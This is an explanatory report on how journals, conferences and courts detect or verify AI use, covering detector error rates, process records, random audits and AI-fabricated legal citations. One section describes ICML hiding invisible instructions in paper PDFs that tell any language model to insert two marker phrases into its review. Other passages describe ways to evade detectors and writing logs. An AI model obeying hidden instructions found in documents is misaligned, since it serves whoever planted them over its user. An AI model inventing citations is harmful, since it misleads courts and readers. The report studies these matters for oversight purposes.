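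To find out why, the researchers trained their own detectors. Detectors trained on rewrites from the model being tested caught nearly all of that model's rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier models caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. These two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. For the other 18 models that had predecessors, the detection rate stayed above 85%.

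Running all 23 detectors and flagging an abstract if any one of them did caught nearly every rewrite, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, since each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A journal that wants to keep false accusations rare has to accept that it will miss text from some new models for a time.

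Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, and its replacement seems no more likely to mistake human writing for AI. The company says Pangram 4 makes one mistake per 24,000 documents (The Decoder, 2026). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that should have contained only human text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works at Pangram, found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of fully AI-generated ones. In the same study, a general chatbot model, Gemini 4 Carbon, did about equally well when asked who had written a text, so publishers no longer need a specialist product to screen for AI.

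The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, doubts figures like these. She objects that Pangram advertises its false positive and false negative rates in separate case studies, though a detector can always lower one by raising the other. She is also suspicious of a result of zero false positives, which Pangram reported for 25,996 student essays, because perfect scores in language technology usually point to a faulty test, such as one whose texts were in the software's training data.

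Her second objection applies even to some independent tests, because Pangram may well have trained on published abstracts from before ChatGPT, which are easy to find online. Texts that were never public are a better check. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labelled them "AI". Both made noticeably more errors when the label "mixed" also counted as a false flag. In the cancer journals' study of submitted manuscripts, Evanko and Di Natale found similarly few false flags outside the abstracts, with 13 in 18,303 methods sections and 4 in 12,908 sets of reviewer comments from before ChatGPT.

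A detector's low error rate also applies only to the kind of text it was tested on. Masrour and colleagues warn that reference lists, templated writing and dense equations produce more false positives than ordinary prose, and that converting a PDF into text can introduce errors. Mathematicians and engineers therefore have more reason than historians to worry that a detector will wrongly flag their work.

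People who try to disguise AI text often succeed. Epoch AI's three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of disguised passages, and about a quarter or more of disguised scientific passages.

### What a flag is worth

The earlier example of an editor with 1,000 papers showed that a flag is less likely to be right when AI use is rare. The same is true when few authors break a rule. If 100 of 1,000 authors break the rule, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 80 authors and wrongly flag 9, so about 90% of its flags would be right. If only 10 authors break the rule, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 10, so about 45% would be right.

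In general, if b is the share of authors who break the rule, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table keeps the sensitivity at 80%. The lowest false-positive rate is the one that Nakajima and Mizuno measured.

| Share of authors breaking the rule | False-positive rate of 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99.8% |
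| 1% | 14% | 45% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 80% |

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give a similar example of a conference with 20,000 submissions. If 1% of authors are in breach, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% accuses 198 who complied and 160 who did not. They add that AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks texts, doesn't change as breaches become rarer, so an editor can't use it to estimate how many accusations will be wrong.

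Even at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, most flagged authors may have followed the rules when breaches are rare, because that rate counts only texts written without AI and most journals allow some AI help. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 authors broke the rule by having AI draft their papers, and 300 others used it to polish their English, as the rule allowed. If the detector catches 8 of the 10 and also flags a tenth of the polished papers, it flags 38 papers from these two groups, and only 21% of those authors broke the rule.

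How often detectors flag polished text is uncertain. Pangram flagged none of the lightly edited passages in the NeurIPS test. In *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) had AI improve the readability of letters to a dermatology journal, and other detectors marked 75% to 85% of the letters as AI-generated. At that rate, detectors in the example above would flag at least 225 authors who followed the rule, along with the 8 who did not.

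Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that greater accuracy can't fix this, because the detector measures something other than the offence. They compare two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a chatbot correct the English, which most rules allow. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, but then writes every word of the review personally. A detector is more likely to flag the first reviewer, who followed the rules. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept that detectors suit a rule against AI-generated text, and the rule for NeurIPS position papers came close to being one. Detectors suit a disclosure mandate much less well, since a flag on a paper whose author disclosed AI editing may only confirm the disclosure.

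### Using a detector only to choose what to read

ICLR, whose 2026 rule allowed AI as long as authors disclosed it, gave its detector a smaller role. The trouble there began with reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his paper and asked for help on social media, and that Pangram responded. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could look for patterns that no single author would notice, and ICLR's chairs thanked them.

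The chairs used detectors to pick out papers and reviews for human chairs to examine. They also invited authors to confidentially report reviews that contained false claims or invented references, and warned that reviewers who posted such reviews could have their own papers rejected.

This protects people from a detector's mistakes, but in practice it turned the rule against undisclosed AI use into mainly a rule against errors. An author who had a chatbot write a whole paper without disclosing it could lose the paper if they were careless, but one who checked every reference left the chairs little evidence to find.

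Some journals don't act on suspicion. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) writes that in two months he received three papers to review that he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required disclosure, but each paper's statement was missing or incomplete. All the editors he wrote to declined to act, and some said they couldn't. They had some reason for caution, because Munger relied on his own judgment, and machine-learning researchers who tried to spot AI-written abstracts did about as well as chance. But authors who hear such stories will conclude that a false statement carries no penalty.

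### Hidden markers at ICML

ICML took a different approach to catching reviewers who had promised not to use AI. It offered two policies for 2026. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use through web search or spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper, according to ICML's published rules. The organisers put reviewers under Policy A only if they had chosen it or had said either policy was fine.

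In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the check. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied out the answer would probably submit a review containing both. A person then inspected every match, partly to exclude reviewers who had noticed the instruction and were only mentioning it.

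The chairs found signs of AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers under Policy A. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the chairs rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. They deleted the 795 reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, along with all their other reviews.

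The chairs put the chance of even one false flag among all the Policy A reviews at one in ten thousand. They chose each paper's two phrases at random, with a chance below one in ten billion of drawing any particular pair. A reviewer working without AI would have to use both by coincidence. If there were 40,000 Policy A reviews, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.02% would wrongly flag about eight, while the markers would almost certainly produce no false flags. An accused reviewer can also check the evidence by comparing the review with the hidden instruction, which nobody can do with a detector's score.

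These reviewers had explicitly agreed to a ban, so the case shows that some people break an attestation even when the rule is clear and they had a choice. It can't show how many do, because the markers catch only reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and use its wording. A chatbot may also fail to follow the instruction, although in the chairs' tests most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The true number of breaches must therefore be higher than 795. The 1% is a share of reviews under both policies, so the share among reviewers who had agreed to the ban was larger.

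The case also doesn't show whether the promise reduced AI use. Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare reviewers who had promised not to use AI with similar reviewers who hadn't, and the promise may have kept some people from using it. The cancer journals, which banned AI in late 2023 without such a check, offer a hint. Detections in their reviewers' comments fell after the ban, then began to rise again, and Evanko and Di Natale's detector still flagged 4.8% of comments in 2024.

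An author's AI statement also differs from a reviewer's promise. A reviewer who agrees in January to avoid AI may mean it but still use AI when several reviews are due in the same week. An author who signs a statement at submission already knows what happened, so a false statement is either a lie or a misunderstanding of the rule. The ICML results can't show which of these is more common, or how often either happens compared with a broken promise.

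NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, said that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He had first recommended rejecting one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to cheat, and he feared other reviewers were making the same mistake. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, responded to such criticism by saying that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews.

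ICML's error figure may not apply to NeurIPS, because the chance of a false match depends on how rare and how varied the phrases are. Sara Atito, a researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. One of the phrases The Transmitter quotes is "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write.

### Writers working in a second language

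The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but classified almost all essays by American eighth-graders correctly. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, attributes the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. The TOEFL writers used a narrower range of words, so their prose was more predictable. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

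Newer detectors do much better on the same texts. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays, but they caution that a company can train its software on a public benchmark, which makes this result weaker evidence. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, responded to the 2023 study by reporting that the gap between native and non-native writers was significant only in texts under 300 words. That paper also notes anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' style for AI. Pangram's 25,996 student essays included English learners, and the company reported no false positives among them, but it too was testing its own product.

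Even an error-free detector could flag non-native English writers more often, because they have more reason to use AI for their English. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI-generated text in their papers. Their detector made very few mistakes on older papers, so most of that gap probably reflects real use. They could not tell whether AI had written the text, translated it or corrected it. A journal that treats every flag as suspicious would investigate many more authors from non-English-speaking countries, often for uses its rules allow.

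Translation is the hardest case for detectors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1's documentation places AI translations outside what the detector can properly judge, and argues that a score alone can't establish where a text came from. An author who writes a paper in Portuguese and has AI translate it has done all the thinking and most of the writing, but the AI produced every English sentence. NeurIPS classed such translation as borderline, and JAMA requires authors to disclose it.

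### What the text cannot show

Detectors judge wording, so they cannot detect AI use by an author who has AI analyse the data, write the code or find the central argument, but then writes the paper unaided. Computer scientists rated AI help with hypotheses as far more important to disclose than help with readability, so detectors are best at finding the uses that readers care least about.

Recent research suggests that software can sometimes tell where a text's ideas came from as well. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to assess separately who had written a text's prose and who had decided what it would say. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time. Most models had the most trouble with texts that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Fable identified the AI's part in 98% of these, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon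 in 30%. But these were stories, in which an AI's plots may be easy to recognise. Nobody has shown that the method can pick out an AI's hypothesis in a cancer paper, where many researchers might have had the same idea.

An editor cannot tell from a text's wording whether a person checked it. The NeurIPS chairs concede that authors who verify every line of AI text often can't be distinguished from authors who verify none. A detector can give the same score to a paper whose author spent a week testing the chatbot's claims and to one whose author never read them.

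## Checking records of how the work was made

Old drafts, saved prompts or AI account logs may show how an author worked, which the finished text often can't. Authors keep some of these records themselves, so editors can easily ask for them, but authors can alter them first. Companies and institutions keep others, which editors can seldom get.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe four levels of evidence. At the first, an editor has only the text. The second adds a detailed disclosure, and the third adds logs of approved AI tools and records of where the text came from. At the fourth, the editor can see most of the work as it happened. The editor has less to infer at each higher level, and can look up what the author did if the record is complete and trusted.

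### Records the author keeps

Online word processors such as Google Docs keep a version history, a series of dated copies of a document. An editor can use it to see when each passage appeared and how later edits changed it. It doesn't show where the passage came from, since an author can type out a chatbot's paragraph from another screen. Authors who hand over a version history also expose their abandoned arguments and their co-authors' mistakes.

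Saved prompts can show uses of AI that aren't visible in a draft, such as asking a chatbot for a hypothesis or a statistical test. But the author chooses which conversations to hand over, and an editor can't tell whether one is missing. Many authors would have little to send, since only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford University Press survey kept a record of their AI use.

A writing-process log records the size and timing of each insertion and deletion. To see what such logs can reveal, Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalysed 1,447 recorded sessions in which people wrote stories and essays and could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. They also used 219 recordings of programmers, some of whom had help from AI. No public recordings exist of people pasting in a whole AI text and tidying it up, so they simulated 400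 such sessions. In each, one to three pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the document, followed by light edits at a real writer's pace.

The largest single burst of text in the simulated sessions was typically 1,477 characters, compared with 167 to 242 in the real sessions. Software trained on timing and size alone caught nearly all the simulated pasting and wrongly flagged only one real writing session and one real programming session. But it often confused people who had accepted several AI suggestions with people who had accepted few or none. Timing is therefore much better for detecting wholesale copying than for checking ordinary disclosures, most of which report help with language.

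Davalos and Zhang note that their result is partly circular, because they defined the behaviour that the software then found. A version that pasted the text in smaller chunks escaped detection 17.5% of the time, and they expect that someone who retyped the AI's text at a natural pace would escape it completely. Innocent habits such as dictating a passage, drafting in another program or starting from a template can also look like pasting. They conclude that a suspicious timeline can be a reason to talk to the writer but can't prove an offence.

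A log is equally limited evidence that someone checked the AI's work. The writers kept 92.8% of the characters that GPT-3 inserted, while the programmers kept 13.7% of accepted code suggestions intact. Programmers can run code and see it fail, which may be why they changed more of it. But a writer who read a sentence carefully and found nothing wrong would leave the same log as one who never read it.

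Some companies now sell tools that keep these logs. Turnitin's Clarity lets teachers set rules on AI and see how students wrote an assignment, and Grammarly's Authorship tracks which text a writer typed, pasted or got from AI. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present an open-source platform that does both and turns each finished session into a certificate. They acknowledge that the platform records when a writer leaves the window but not where the writer goes, so someone can retype an essay from a phone and receive a certificate that makes the typing look honest.

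Software can also do the typing. When Zhu and colleagues had an AI agent operate the platform through a browser, their detector caught it in 17 of 20 sessions and flagged none of 17 human sessions. But a detector that wrongly flags 16% of human sessions would still flag none of 17 about one time in twenty.

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on an online workshop about assessing computing courses, describes a fairness session in which every participant who collected process records declined to grade them. Students left out uses or reported only the harmless ones, and some declared no AI use to avoid writing up the details. One proposal asked students to submit AI logs and a video reflection with their work, but the facilitator who reported it had tried videos himself and found students using AI to script them. Nobody at the workshop could name a process record that AI couldn't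 fabricate.

### The NeurIPS evidence file

The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS requested process records for 123 suspect papers to show that AI had made only minor changes. To keep a paper in the conference, its authors had to send a link to an online copy whose version history covered the work before and after they used AI. They also had to mark three versions and write an analysis of the changes between them.

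| Part of the file | What authors had to show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Version before AI | They had developed the substance without AI | Whether a chatbot supplied ideas that they then typed in |
| Version right after the main AI edits | The AI had added no new substance | Smaller AI edits made at other times |
| Final paper | Their later edits showed that people had checked the AI's text | Careful checks that led to no edits |

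Suppose an author wrote a rough draft of 4,000 words, and a chatbot expanded it to 6,000. If the extra words only spell out the author's argument, the author can match each new paragraph to a sentence in the draft. If they include an objection and a reply that the draft lacks, the AI contributed substance and the paper broke the rule. The chairs would have to judge many cases in between, such as a new example that illustrates a point already in the draft.

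The file is harder to forge than most records authors keep themselves. An online editor dates each version automatically, so a history invented after the chairs' request would have dates later than the submission. A forger would have to plan ahead, and authors will have time to do so if this kind of audit trail becomes the default in future years, as the chairs expect. Someone could ask a chatbot for a rough draft, retype it as the "pre-AI" version, and have the chatbot polish it.

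The request also came late for authors who had followed the rules, because the policy had not told them to save their drafts. The chairs said they might accept other well-justified evidence, which could have helped people who work offline. Authors whose papers the chairs had rejected outright ordinarily could not send a file, although a version history is the evidence most likely to clear someone the detector wrongly flagged.

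The deadline for the files was 15 June 2026. The chairs do not appear to have published how many authors sent one, how many appeals succeeded or how long the files took to judge. At two hours per file, the work would have taken one person about six weeks. The number of successful appeals would also have helped test the detector, because each one came from an author who proved compliance after the score had suggested a violation.

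### Records that someone else keeps

An AI company can see which account sent a prompt, when, and what the chatbot answered. With that log, an editor could check how much of the chatbot's text appears in the published paper. The log would not cover a second account, another company's chatbot or a model running on the author's own computer, and it couldn't prove who typed the prompts. It would also contain everything else the author had asked about, from unpublished data to medical worries. AI companies have no duty to report to journals, and no journal seems to have an arrangement to consult their logs. An author can volunteer a copy, but the editor still couldn't tell whether conversations were missing.

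Institutions can keep narrower logs by providing the AI tool themselves. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia call this approved-tool routing. They cite the NeurIPS main track, which in 2026 let reviewers use only a conference-approved language model, and only on certain papers. The conference can then record what reviewers ask the model without monitoring their computers, and confidential manuscripts stay inside its own system. Text in a review that looks AI-written but matches nothing in the log would suggest that the reviewer used an outside tool. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia add that no conference yet uses these logs as evidence under a stated procedure with a limit on false accusations and a way to contest a finding.

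People can still avoid an approved tool. A student who wants a chatbot to write a whole essay has good reason to use a personal account, so a university's log would mostly record the uses that students don't mind the university seeing.

A signed provenance record is harder to alter undetected. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the record has changed since. The Humanly certificate is signed this way. But *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, notes that a valid signature doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. The person who copied an essay from a phone would still receive a valid signature on a record of typing.

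Watermarks, which are statistical signals that an AI company builds into its model's text, can also be evidence of where a text came from. Davalos and Zhang observe that a watermark shows that a model was involved but not how, so text by a writer who worked closely with the AI would carry the same mark as text by one who pasted its answer.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it can show | What it misses | Cost |
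|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Author, often through an online editor | When text appeared and changed | Where typed text came from | Exposes drafts; slow to read |
| Saved prompts | Author | What the author asked and the AI answered | Conversations left out | Author must save and sort them |
| Writing-process log | Author or platform | Large pastes, rhythm of typing | Light AI help; copying by hand | Records people as they write |
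| AI company's log | AI company | Use of one account | Other accounts and tools | Exposes unrelated private questions |
| Institutional account | University or conference | Use of the approved tool | Use of any other tool | Staff may see students' or reviewers' prompts |
| Signed provenance record | Whoever receives a copy | Nobody has altered the record | Anything outside the recording | Needs special software |

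### When outsiders report the same facts

In medicine, researchers can check doctors' self-reported conflicts of interest against a third-party record, without the doctors' help. American drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, and the federal government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. *High Rates of Financial Conflict-of-Interest Non-Disclosure in High-Impact US Medical Journals*, an interview with one group that did such a check, covers 106 doctors who had published randomized trials and received payments.

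| Share of payments that the doctor disclosed | Doctors |
|---|---|
| All | 20 (19%) |
| At least half, but not all | 35 (33%) |
| Some, but less than half | 18 (17%) |
| None | 33 (31%) |

Some of these omissions may be innocent, since a journal may ask only about recent payments or those relevant to the study, while companies report much more. Companies can also make mistakes. Even so, nearly a third of the doctors disclosed none of the payments that companies had reported. Evidently, a record that outsiders can check doesn't make people disclose fully if they don't expect anyone to check it.

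Tax authorities do make the comparison routinely. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits found hardly any evasion on income that someone else also reports to the tax authority, as an employer reports wages. According to the working paper, also titled *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for such income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that about 2% of the total went undeclared (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%). Nearly nine tenths of that undeclared income came from the 5% that only taxpayers reported.

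The size of the gap doesn't prove that third-party reports caused it. The experimenters randomized the audits and the letters, but not whether income was self-reported or reported by a third party. People with self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from wage earners in other ways. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, nonetheless attributes the low overall rate more to information that makes cheating difficult than to moral reluctance. The audits also found only what auditors could trace, so the true rate for self-reported income may be higher than 37%.

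AI use is almost entirely self-reported, and that would be hard to change. A drug company's payment to a doctor is a single transaction, and the company already has the date, amount and name in its accounts. But an author may consult a chatbot hundreds of times for one paper, and a monthly subscription doesn't show which paper the chatbot helped with. A useful report would have to link individual conversations to individual manuscripts, so AI companies would have to read the conversations or hand them over. Most authors would reasonably consider that worse than undisclosed editing.

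### Auditing at random

An institution without third-party reports can still pick a few submissions at random and closely examine their process records. If a journal audits 10% of its papers with a sensitivity of 80%, an author who hides AI use has an 8% chance (0.1 × 0.8) of being caught. Under the earlier assumptions, with a sanction ten times as large as the disclosure penalty, an author does better by disclosing once that chance passes about 9%. The journal would therefore need to audit about 11% of its papers.

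The table shows the share of papers a journal would have to audit in different situations, with the other assumptions as before.

| Situation | Chance of discovery needed | Share to audit at 80% sensitivity | Share to audit at 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use allowed, sanction of 10 | 9% | 11% | 22% |
| AI use allowed, no formal sanction | 67% | 83% | Impossible |
| 10% chance that disclosure itself brings a sanction of 10 | 17% | 22% | 43% |
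| AI use banned, sanction of 10 | 96% | Impossible | Impossible |

Random audits could therefore support a disclosure mandate for permitted uses, but they can't persuade people to confess to banned ones. They could still catch some people who break the ban, which may deter others.

Nobody has measured the sensitivity of an audit that relies on authors' own records, and 80% may be too high an estimate. Sensitivity would have been high for the crude pasting that Davalos and Zhang simulated, but an author who lets a chatbot choose the hypothesis and then types the paper by hand might pass any such audit. The NeurIPS chairs could have made a first estimate if they had also requested files from a random sample of papers with low detector scores.

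Authors respond to how likely they think an audit is, so an institution has to announce its audits. The Danish letters did this, and NBER reports that announcing a high probability of a future audit raised substantial extra tax revenue. A journal could publish the share of papers it audits each year and how many statements it found to be false.

Audits mostly take up the time of people who have done nothing wrong. If a journal receives 1,000 papers, 20% of which involve undisclosed AI use, and audits 100 at random, it would catch about 16 of the 20 authors in the sample who hid their use. The other 80 would have to assemble records only to show that they complied. An announced audit would also lead many authors outside the sample to save drafts and prompts in case they are audited. Auditing papers that a detector has flagged would be more efficient, but it would fall more heavily on people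 writing in a second language, and a request for records would imply an accusation, which a random draw avoids.

The draw also has to be independent of whether an author disclosed AI use. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that people will declare less if they suspect that declaring AI use invites scrutiny. Auditing mainly the papers with AI statements would give honest users another reason not to disclose.

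The other serious objection is surveillance. A reviewer's keystrokes reveal hesitation and discarded opinions as well as AI use, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a conference that logged them would replace one failure of governance with another. In a survey of people who had tried Humanly, some writers were uneasy about the detailed recording, although most valued having evidence of their authorship. The people Zhu and colleagues recruited to inspect certificates were more enthusiastic, perhaps partly because their own work was not being recorded.

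Davalos and Zhang suggest ways to limit the intrusion. Their method needs only the size and timing of changes, not the words. For programmers, it worked on snapshots 15 to 45 seconds apart, which many editors already save. They would require institutions to tell students in advance what they log, show students the same timeline that teachers see, and measure error rates across groups of students before using the system. First- and second-language writers pause differently, so a rule tuned to one group could wrongly flag writers in the other.

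An audit designed to measure the disclosure gap can be much smaller than one designed to deter. If 20% of papers contain undisclosed AI use, a random sample of n papers gives an estimate with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

For a sample of 300 papers, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so if the true rate is 20%, the estimate would usually fall between 15.5% and 24.5%. The margin is about the same whether the journal receives 5,000 papers or 100,000. These figures assume that the audit catches every case. If it caught only 80% of cases, it would find undisclosed use in about 16% of the sample. The editor would have to divide that by 0.8 to recover the 20%, which would increase the margin to about 5.2 points.

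Missing records would distort the estimate more than sampling error would. Suppose 60 of the 300 authors send nothing, and the audit finds undisclosed use in 48 of the other 240 papers. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 60 hid anything, to 36%, if all of them did. Most of the mathematicians De Bie wrote to did not reply, so the number of missing records may be higher than 60. An editor who promised not to punish anyone in the sample would probably receive more files and get a better estimate, but would lose the threat of punishment that makes an audit a deterrent. A large journal could run separate audits for estimation and deterrence, if authors believed the promise.

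## Checking the work instead of the tool

Audits take up honest authors' time, and someone who retypes a chatbot's text can still pass one. Some people in publishing would rather stop asking about tools, check the paper itself and hold the author responsible for everything in it. Two readers argued for this in the comments on Avi Staiman's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026). One, a peer reviewer, wrote that nobody should care about AI use if a submission is good and original. The other said that authors answer for every word they submit and can't blame a chatbot for a mistake, so it doesn't matter whether they used one.

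Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*, an account of a debate on research and publishing, describes a similar proposal from Professor Morgan-Thomas. She wants institutions to ask whether researchers can defend the claims they publish. She argues that a ban on AI would be hard to enforce, and that disclosure could become an empty performance if authors don't also have to answer for what they wrote.

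An institution that checks only the work also avoids the disclosure penalty, because authors make no statement that a reader could hold against them. They also have nothing to gain by lying about their AI use. But someone has to find the faults, which is much easier in some fields than in others. It is easiest in court, where the most common fault is a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

### Invented citations in court

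Judges became alarmed about AI in 2023 because of *Mata v. Avianca*. Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, that the plaintiff's AI-generated brief in that earlier case cited seven nonexistent cases. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the judge sanctioned two lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He was quoting Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, which sets out an old duty. Lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. A judge who looks up a case and finds nothing can enforce that duty without knowing whether a chatbot, a junior colleague or the lawyer invented it.

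Some judges still wanted a separate rule for AI, and by August 2023 four had issued orders, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). Judge Vaden's order required lawyers to name the program, mark every passage drafted with its help, and certify that using it had not exposed confidential information.

The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule for all its filings on 22 November 2023. Haynes Boone's *Strench in Texas Lawbook* (2023) reprints the text. Filers would have ticked one of two boxes to state either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed everything it wrote, much the same choice as in the Jacksonville order. The court could have struck out a document and sanctioned its signer for a material misrepresentation on the form.

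Thirteen judges, professors and lawyers sent comments, many objecting that existing rules already required accuracy. An article in The Texas Lawbook also warned of "satellite litigation", side disputes over lawyers' use of AI instead of the case. The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in June 2024. In a short notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

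In *Fletcher*, a lawyer's reply brief attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, all of which they could establish from the cited cases and the court record. They asked about AI only afterwards, when they wanted to know how the lawyer had verified the brief. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. Asked directly, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she had named, found none of the false quotations, and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief.

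The judges fined the lawyer $2,500 under rules that cover any misconduct, and Elrod wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid. She had a strong reason to admit her AI use, but did not do so at first. In June 2025, after a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly, she had sworn that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. She filed the faulty brief about three months later.

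Other courts have taken the Fifth Circuit's view. The Sixth Circuit used its ordinary rule on misconduct in an appeal to sanction two Tennessee lawyers over more than 24 fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a district judge held that a lawyer's duty and the standard for sanctions stay the same whether or not the lawyer used AI.

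The Tenth Circuit in Denver decided the other way in November 2026. From January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation in a filing prepared with AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court can strike out a filing that breaks the rule, refuse to consider the affected argument or dismiss the appeal. The certificate is mostly a reminder of an existing duty. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had this duty but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings from people who had ignored it, as InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reported in Ukrainian.

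A 2026 Florida Supreme Court rule requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This covers both a case the lawyer misremembered and one a chatbot invented. New York's courts tell lawyers that they need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document that they did so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

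Rules about the tool can also exempt unreliable tools, and the western North Carolina order may do this by allowing AI within traditional research services. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer could have complied with the order and still cited an invented case in a filing.

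Differing court orders on AI create extra work. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* lists 145 entries that require disclosure, verification or both, and five that prohibit AI. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, the retired judge Paul Grimm warned that lawyers who practise in several courts will make mistakes if every judge has their own order.

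### How many false citations courts find

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of legal cases in which someone cited AI-invented material. He had identified 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

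Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin's figures have fallen since, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although he may still add recent cases. He mainly credits better AI models. Certification orders may also have helped, but the worldwide total doesn't distinguish courts that have them from courts that don't. The database also leaves out any false citation that nobody noticed.

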